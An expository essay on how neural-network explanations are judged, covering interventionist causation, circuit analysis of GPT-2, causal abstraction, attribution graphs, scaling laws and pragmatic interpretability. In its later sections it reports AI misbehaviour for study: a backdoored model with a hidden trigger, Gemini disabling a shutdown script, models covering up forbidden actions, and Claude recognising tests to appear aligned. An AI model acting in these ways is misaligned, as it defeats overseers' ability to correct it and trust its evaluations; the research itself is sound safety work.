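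Activities are causes, so researchers need a way to tell causes from correlations. James Woodward proposes that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. By this test, a barometer's reading doesn't cause a storm, because moving the needle wouldn't change the weather. Lowering the air pressure would change both the reading and the weather, but it can't show whether the reading causes the storm, because air pressure affects the weather without going through the barometer.

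On Woodward's account, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them. Woodward also replaces laws with a weaker requirement, invariance, which means that a relationship holds across some range of changes. Hooke's law explains the force of a spring over a range of extensions, even though it fails if the spring is stretched until it breaks. A claim about a neural network can similarly hold for one kind of sentence and fail for others.

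Defining causation in terms of interventions may seem circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Woodward replies that we can recognise an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Making Things Happen* accepts this reply if the theory is about how to test causal claims, but not if it is about what they mean. Circuits researchers mostly need the tests, so the objection matters little to them. They are also unusually well placed to run them, because they can set any activation to any value.

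Finding a cause is only part of finding a mechanism. Disabling part of a network can show that the part affects the network's behaviour without showing what the part does, just as a randomised trial can show that a drug cures a disease without showing how.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, under which a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part's activity changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part's activity. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates this with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. Biologists can disable a touch-sensitive neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, or stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm backs away without a touch. They can also touch the worm and record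 the neuron's activity.

Critics argue that the test is incoherent because the neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing away, and wholes don't cause their own parts. Nobody can intervene on the whole behaviour while leaving all its parts alone, so Woodward's definition of an intervention seems to rule the test out. Craver and colleagues respond that the biologist who touches the worm changes the input to the behaviour, not the behaviour as a whole. Together, the three experiments show that the neuron's firing lies causally between the touch and the retreat, which is good evidence that the neuron is a component.

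They also require that artificially produced activity match natural activity in kind and in rough size. For example, touching a worm on the head makes a neuron fire faster, and extreme overstimulation can kill that neuron, but it doesn't follow that the touch kills it.

It is easy to mistake what an activation in a neural network can do for what it normally does. Suppose researchers multiply an activation by fifty and a chatbot starts talking about bridges. This shows that the activation can make the chatbot talk about bridges, but not that it does so in ordinary conversations, where the activation may never be a tenth as large.

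Anything that passes the test is a component, but a real component can fail it. For example, disabling a part may change nothing if a spare takes over.

### Four conditions and a conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this tradition to neural networks. They count an explanation as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself. For a language model, it explains why the network gives each possible next word the probability it does, but not how the surrounding software chooses among those words, searches the web or passes messages to other models. This leaves out a lot, because people use whole systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an account of the network may not explain what a complicated system does, and they regard the restriction as a historical accident of the field.

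An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to useful idealisations that may not correspond to anything real. The AND-OR model from the previous section would fail this standard because its proponents claim only that it matches the network's outputs.

A causal-mechanistic explanation must give a continuous chain of causes from input to output. Statistical correlations, statements of purpose and derivations from general laws don't provide one. An explanation is falsifiable if some experiment could show it to be wrong. For example, "this head copies whichever name it attends to" is much easier to test than "this head helps with grammar".

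These conditions lead to a demanding idea of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Many researchers call an explanation faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate activations that the explanation implies at each layer to be close to the real ones. For example, if two programs sort a list correctly by different methods, a description of one is behaviourally faithful to the other but not explanatorily faithful.

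They also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by changing the activations. The probes that detected the hidden trigger with a score above 99% established only the first criterion, that the activations carry information about the trigger.

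None of this guarantees that people can find such explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine "alien concepts", which a network relies on but which no human could understand even with help. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that, despite any such concepts, humans can understand everything important (the strong form) or most of what is important (the weak form) for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, which they haven't yet defined. They offer no argument that either form is true, but they argue that the field depends on the weak form and that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

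### How researchers find a circuit

Circuits researchers begin by choosing a behaviour narrow enough to measure with one number. They write pairs of inputs that differ only in the respect relevant to the behaviour. Then they use activation patching, which means running the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those recorded on the other, and see how much the number changes. They keep the parts that make a difference, work backwards to the parts that feed them, and state an algorithm that these parts seem to carry out, which they then test with new experiments.

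One reason to swap activations rather than set them to zero is that zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the network may depend on the usual average, so zeroing a part can disrupt computations unrelated to the behaviour. The same problem arose in choosing a baseline value for a masked word. Activations recorded on a similar sentence are also more likely to stay within their natural range, as Craver's matching requirement specifies.

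*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known example of this method. It studies GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, but the task studied in the paper is still used as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

The task is to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains. To measure performance, Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's output score from the right name's. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name scored higher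 in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The 2026 study reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because it requires the right name to score higher than every other word, not just the other name.

Wang and colleagues took the replacement activations from versions of the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and there was no right answer. To find the heads that affect the output directly, they first replaced each head's contribution to the output without changing its effects on other heads, a refinement they call path patching. Only a few heads made much difference. Three of them, the "name mover" heads, mostly attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs in more than 95% of samples, compared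 with less than 20% for an average head.

To find out why these heads attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues patched the part of the computation that determines where the name movers attend. They found that four other heads, which they call S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), steer the name movers away from "John". When they replaced the output of these four heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

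The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that act at the second "John". Some of these attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Others are induction heads, the pattern-continuing heads described earlier, whose output here unexpectedly indicates where the first "John" was.

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The score fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. They suspect dropout during training causes this. They also found two heads that lower the score of the right name, perhaps because hedging reduces the loss when the model is wrong.

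### Scoring the circuit

The final circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues describe this as 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and word position, although 26 heads is about 18% of the model's 144. They judged the circuit by three criteria.

Their test of faithfulness is behavioural in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. They ran the circuit alone by setting every other head to its average activation on the three-name sentences. The circuit's score differed from the whole model's by 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

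A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half the mechanism. Imagine a network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. One of them alone is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask for completeness, which means that the circuit and the model should remain similar when both lose the same parts. If F is the average score, M the model and C the circuit, then

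|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set of parts K in the circuit. There are far too many sets to check them all. When the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the differences were small. But when they searched for the worst sets they could find, the difference reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original score. Something outside the circuit can therefore do much of the work when certain parts are missing, and the account doesn't explain what.

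The third criterion, minimality, requires that the circuit contain nothing irrelevant. For every head in the circuit, Wang and colleagues found some situation, usually with other heads already removed, in which removing that head changed the score by at least 1% of the original. Each head can therefore affect the score, but some affect it very little.

A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score still came within 0.1 of the whole model. Only the completeness tests revealed its defects, and the two circuits did about equally badly under the search for the worst sets.

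A better sign is that the circuit led to a new prediction. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as one about Mary having a good day, between the introduction of the two names and John's gift. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%. But the researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

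Some of the arrows in Machamer, Darden and Craver's sense are also missing. Wang and colleagues couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left out the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. The model can still do the task if it loses any one MLP layer other than the first, but not if it loses all the later ones at once. These gaps make the circuit a mechanism sketch by Craver's standard.

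### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a formal test for comparing an algorithm with a network. The researcher must supply an algorithm with named intermediate variables and an alignment that specifies which activations in the network are supposed to carry each variable.

For the names task, the algorithm might have a variable D for the position of the repeated name, with the value 1 if the first name is repeated and 2 if the second is. The algorithm outputs the name in the other position. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", D is 2 and the output is "Mary". Now take a second sentence, "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", where D is 1. If we keep the first sentence but set D to its value in the second, the algorithm will output "John". The network should do the same when we run it on the first sentence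 with the corresponding activations from the second. In symbols, the requirement is

N(b, with A set to A(s)) = H(b, with D set to D(s)),

where N is the network's output, H the algorithm's, b the first input, s the second and A the activations aligned with D. If this holds for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network over those inputs. In practice, researchers report the proportion of pairs for which it holds.

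The test can separate algorithms that give the same answers. If the network tracked which name is repeated rather than where it is, the activations from the second sentence would carry "Anna", which doesn't help choose between Mary and John, so the answer would probably stay the same. In a less formal experiment of this kind, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the heads that detect repetition with output from sentences where the position was different. The score fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the names but kept the position, the fall was less than 8% as large. The repetition detectors therefore pass mostly positional information to the S-inhibition heads.

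This comes closer to explanatory faithfulness than comparing outputs does, because it checks the intermediate steps. But the result depends on the inputs and the alignment the researcher chose, and more than one algorithm may pass.

### Attribution graphs

The names task took a team of researchers a great deal of work. It suits an analysis in terms of heads, but Williams and colleagues note that a network's obvious components often don't have clear roles. Anthropic (2025) describes addressing this by first finding interpretable building blocks and then working out how they interact.

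The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLP layers. It has many more units than the original layers, with only a few active at a time, and is trained to reproduce what those layers compute. Because so few units are active, each is more likely to respond to something recognisable, such as references to Texas. Substituting these units for the original layers produces a replacement model, whose most likely next word matches the original model's in only about half of cases.

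For a given prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the original layer's output and that of the replacement units. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. With both changes, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. An attribution graph shows how the input words, active units and error terms contribute to one another and to the output, leaving out the weaker connections.

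In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows "Dallas" activating units for Texas, which combine with units for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, they replaced the activity of the Texas units with activity for California, and the original model output "Sacramento".

The error terms guarantee that a graph's output matches the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. The matching theorem for interactions had the same weakness. Each error term is a gap in the mechanism, because it affects later parts of the graph but nothing in the graph explains where it came from. Fixing the attention patterns creates another gap, because the graph can't show why a head attends to one word and not another, which is most of what needs explaining in the names task. The researchers estimate that their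 graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Are neurons the real parts?

A more basic worry is whether the replacement units are parts of the original network at all. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an image recogniser, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A network with a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. It can therefore represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, though the features then interfere slightly with one another. If so, studying neurons one at a time is the wrong way to find features.

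Training a second model to separate the features requires further assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that sparse autoencoders, a closely related tool, are based on the assumptions that few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction in activation space. The tool may still produce units that are easy to interpret even if these assumptions are wrong.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the original case for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its early evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in the image recogniser InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there to recover later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads out that combination,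 and knows of no other published circuit with the structure such storage would require.

If superposition is right, each neuron in a smaller network should represent more unrelated things. Cammarata instead expects each neuron to cover a broader category, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the smaller networks did cover broader categories. With these improvements, and no change in size or training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

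The evidence from language models is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job broadens to include related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

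Cammarata calls the view a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether to include weak activations. A 2021 study of the language model BERT gives some reason for caution. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that strongly activated a neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. Finding a recognisable job for a neuron also doesn't establish its causal role, so to meet the mechanistic standard, researchers still have to show what later parts of the network do with its output.

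If Cammarata is right, researchers could trace circuits through the network's own neurons, without a replacement model or the error terms needed to correct it, and the practical benefit could be large. The dispute also bears on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ontic condition, because everyone agrees that neurons exist, but replacement units count as real parts only if they correspond to something the network uses.

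### The objection from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think it is a mistake to start by looking for a network's parts. Their commentary, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), compares neural networks to weather systems and brains. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. They argue that the useful regularities in systems with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections are at a higher level.

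They also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's track record. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to find components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Other researchers have removed entire layers from models without changing the models' overall behaviour much. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, for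 instance to make a model more honest.

Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at different levels. An explanation of how a worm moves can treat a neuron firing as a single activity, while an explanation of the firing itself describes a mechanism involving ion channels. Both explanations are equally mechanistic, and neither has to start from the smallest parts. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the charge that circuits research is reductionist.

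This reply seems right. The account of the names task describes heads that copy names and detect repetition, not individual multiplications. A pattern across many neurons could also be a component, if researchers showed what produces it and what it affects. But the reply also makes it harder to insist that the parts be real. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true way to divide up a network, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. The more weight usefulness carries, the less it matters whether the parts are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on what someone wants to do with an explanation, but they also hold that there is a single underlying explanation for it to match.

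Appealing to levels doesn't answer the compression argument either, because a model's behaviour may have no short and accurate description at any level. A better answer is that nobody has to explain the whole model at once. Wang and colleagues needed only 26 heads because they chose one narrow behaviour. They also used their account to identify an unusual case, the passage in which both names appear twice, so a short explanation can still reveal some exceptions. But they didn't fully explain that weakness, and they were studying a small model on a task with a one-word answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about exceptions that nobody has thought to test, in models thousands of times larger.

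## The predictive standard and its pragmatic form

Someone deciding whether to release a chatbot may care what its answers will be but not which attention heads are involved in them. This makes the predictive standard attractive, but people who appeal to prediction can mean different things, some much easier to defend than others.

Almost everyone agrees that a test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what will happen in cases that weren't used to produce it. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 to make mistakes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to explanations of everyday behaviour. For example, if misleading parameter names cause Google's Gemma model to make a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

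A much stronger claim is that explaining something is just being able to predict it. Hempel and Oppenheim came close to this view, though they also required true laws. The barometer is a counterexample, because its reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. One could reply that an explanation must also predict the effects of deliberate changes, but then this view is hard to tell apart from Woodward's.

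People can reject that claim and still think that prediction is enough for safety. For example, a sailor can stay in port when the barometer falls while accepting that the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

The case for the predictive standard is quite strong. An operator has to decide whether to release a model, which tasks to give it and when a person should check its work, and all of these decisions depend on what the model will do. If two explanations lead to the same forecasts under every possible condition, choosing between them won't change any decision. Forecasts can also be scored. If someone gives each of a thousand tasks a 10% chance of failure, about a hundred should fail. Understanding has no comparable score, and the feeling of understanding is a poor substitute. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations,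 and found "activity" that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Forecasts based on that activity would have failed on new photographs. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

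The argument is weaker if operators can only forecast by extrapolating from past behaviour, because they also need to know what will happen after they change something. It therefore matters how much such extrapolation can predict.

### Forecasts without a mechanism

Scaling laws are the best-known example. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

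L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues then used roughly as much computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, so the forecast was useful even though it used no knowledge of what happened inside either network.

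But the formula forecasts only an average. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 14%. Nobody can infer from this whether the model can do long division or will help a user make a weapon. Rare failures barely affect the average, so a model with a hidden trigger could have almost the same loss as one without. The constants also apply only to models trained in a similar way on similar text. And the fit doesn't explain why the curve has this shape, which learning-dynamics theorists try to derive.

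Operators more often want to know whether a model will succeed at a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Zhou and colleagues behind the interaction theory) notes that an average score helps little with this. DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on a well-known mathematics exam, but using that average to predict its success would give the same estimate for the easiest question and the hardest.

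Their alternative is to rate each question by the abilities it demands. They wrote 18 rubrics for abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds, each running from 0 to "5 or more". For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble, which Anne moved while Sally was away, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. They also ran 15 language models on the questions and defined a model's ability on each rubric as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

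Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We can predict that the model will fail, because the question needs a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. For the real forecasts, the researchers trained a simple classifier for each model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this with two predictors that work from the text of the question, a fine-tuned LLaMA language model and one that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The table gives the chance that each predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, where random guessing scores 0.5.

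| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they take about four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. They do better than the fine-tuned model on new benchmarks. Their probabilities are also fairly accurate, with predicted success rates differing from actual ones by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

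The forecasts get worse mainly for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the score falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the drop to too few very hard questions and too little variety in how demands are combined, and they expect a better set of questions to close most of the gap. This is plausible, but they haven't shown it. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* page. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller test sets.

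They call their method explanatory as well as predictive because they can use it to answer questions like "would the model succeed if the question required less reasoning?" It wouldn't meet the mechanistic standard, since an ability here is a summary of successes and failures, not a part of the network. A bigger problem for safety is that the scales measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. The model with the hidden trigger, for example, was always able to write secure code. The researchers suggest that others could add scales for tendencies.

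Harmful tendencies are hard to forecast because the worst cases are rare. A safety test might use a thousand prompts, while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts can both get a refusal in a test even though one would produce the behaviour once in a million attempts and the other once in ten thousand.

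They then estimate how much worse the worst prompts get as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. The researchers fit these to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst in a thousand succeeds once in ten thousand. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and the formula implies that it will shrink by a third again with each further factor of ten. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts.

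To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some prompt would elicit a harmful response more than half the time.

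They also forecast how system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) would affect whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering multiple-choice questions, chose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has passed 50%, and in those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

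I would not expect anyone to get this far by running more ordinary tests of the same size.

Even so, a 50-fold error is large, and the forecasts have no margin of error, whereas testers can get statistical bounds from random samples. Nobody has checked the method at the scale of billions of prompts. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

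### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

If forecasts can do this well without knowledge of a network's internals, researchers who study those internals have to show that their work adds something. The pragmatic form of the predictive standard is to judge an interpretability method by how much more it helps with a measurable task than the simplest alternative does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had adopted this approach and given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal.

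The team starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its developers. It then chooses a proxy task, a problem on today's models whose solution would be good evidence of progress. The team first tries the methods that take the least effort, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team did not need to examine its activations.

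Work on sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations using a few active units at a time, did a lot to change the team's mind. The team spent much of 2024 on them, often trying to reconstruct the activations more accurately, but nobody could say how useful a given improvement in accuracy was. The researchers had also made a testable prediction, that a classifier built from a few interpretable units would handle unfamiliar inputs better than a plain probe, which can use any direction in the activations. An earlier post from the team, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), reports a test of this prediction on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The plain probes did very well, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, where the classifiers built from autoencoder units did worse.

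Nanda and colleagues mention one study with the opposite result, in which autoencoders did better at detecting personal information, though not on English-only data. The team still recommends autoencoders for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. They have helped show, for instance, that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. But the team would probably have taken much longer to discover the weaknesses of autoencoders if it had kept measuring reconstruction.

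Later comparisons have had mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether a model's own neurons are useful without extra training. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

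Karvonen and colleagues tested more directly whether reading a model's activations helps predict its behaviour. An AI agent looked through the model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. A second agent saw the original transcript and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this agent could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The three tools tested included a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of them improved the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone.

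The tools sometimes helped the agent, but at other times they missed the relevant information or misled it. Their outputs usually described the prompt feature and the behaviour, both of which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never stated whether one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive. They add that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and that the tools might do better on behaviours such as a model writing code to fool a grader.

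Some evidence supports this. Anthropic gave natural-language autoencoders to agents investigating a model trained to have a hidden goal, and these agents found the root cause more effectively than the baselines did. So the same kind of tool can help an investigator find a suspected cause and still be of little use for predicting what an edit will do.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift to DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know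 why.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepMind's team recommended starting with methods like reading the reasoning because they work so well. If they stop working, then by the same pragmatic standard, looking at activations will be the better choice. Lindsey's team also wants to explain bad behaviour by finding its root causes, not just forecast it.

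*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if every method has to beat a baseline that ignores the model's internals, research will survive by beating the baseline, whether or not it produces any understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories in advance. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do. They also allow proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the effect of an intervention and then trying it. This answers part of the criticism, though a theory that needs ten years before it predicts anything would still struggle to get support.

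*Balancing Rigor and Utility* raises the more practical problem of how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves describe a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

### When conditions change

Any predictor fitted to past behaviour can fail when conditions change. For GPT-4o, the word-embedding predictor in the table scored 0.85 on familiar tasks but 0.40 on new benchmarks, which is worse than a coin toss. Someone who saw only the first score could not have known that the predictor would fail on the new benchmarks.

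The problem is worse if the model can tell when it is being tested. Nanda and colleagues report that the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. More tests of the same kind would only have made the 0% look more certain. Lindsey's team instead found a direction in the activations associated with awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

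The 8% does not measure the true rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness and the tests were artificial. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour the researchers saw. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but say that researchers need to check for it. Still, intervening on the activations showed that the 0% was not a safe basis for a forecast, and the researchers didn't need a full circuit to do it.

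Mechanistic accounts can also fail under new conditions, as the findings about Chinchilla's components and the BERT neuron did, so this argument supports the mechanistic standard less than it seems to. Researchers find a mechanism by experimenting on some inputs, so the claim that it will operate in the same way on others is itself a prediction. Like any other prediction, it can be trusted only once it has turned out to be right about new cases. Such testing is difficult where safety most needs it because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, developers tend to use interpretability tools on questions whose answers they can't check directly. The best they can do is test the tools on similar questions that they can check.

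Knowing the mechanism can still help researchers choose new cases to test. If they had tested the model with the hidden trigger only on 2023 prompts, finding a part of the network that seems to detect the year would give them a reason to try 2024 prompts. But they would not know whether they had understood what that part does until they ran those prompts.

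## Learning-dynamics theory, which aims to unify and predict at once

Learning-dynamics theorists hope to derive scaling laws and other regularities, along with the constants that researchers now have to fit, from the training process. If they succeed, a single theory will connect many facts about networks and predict new ones, so it could meet both the unification and predictive standards.

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". In physics, mechanics describes how forces move objects through space. Training moves a network through the space of possible weights, and the slope of the loss plays the part of the force. They offer five kinds of progress as evidence that such a theory is emerging:

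- Theorists have found simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly.
- Networks often become easier to analyse as some quantity, such as the number of units in a layer, grows towards infinity.
- Some aggregate measurements, such as the loss, follow simple empirical laws.
- Researchers increasingly understand how to choose hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, such as the learning rate (the step size η).
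- Networks of different designs often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

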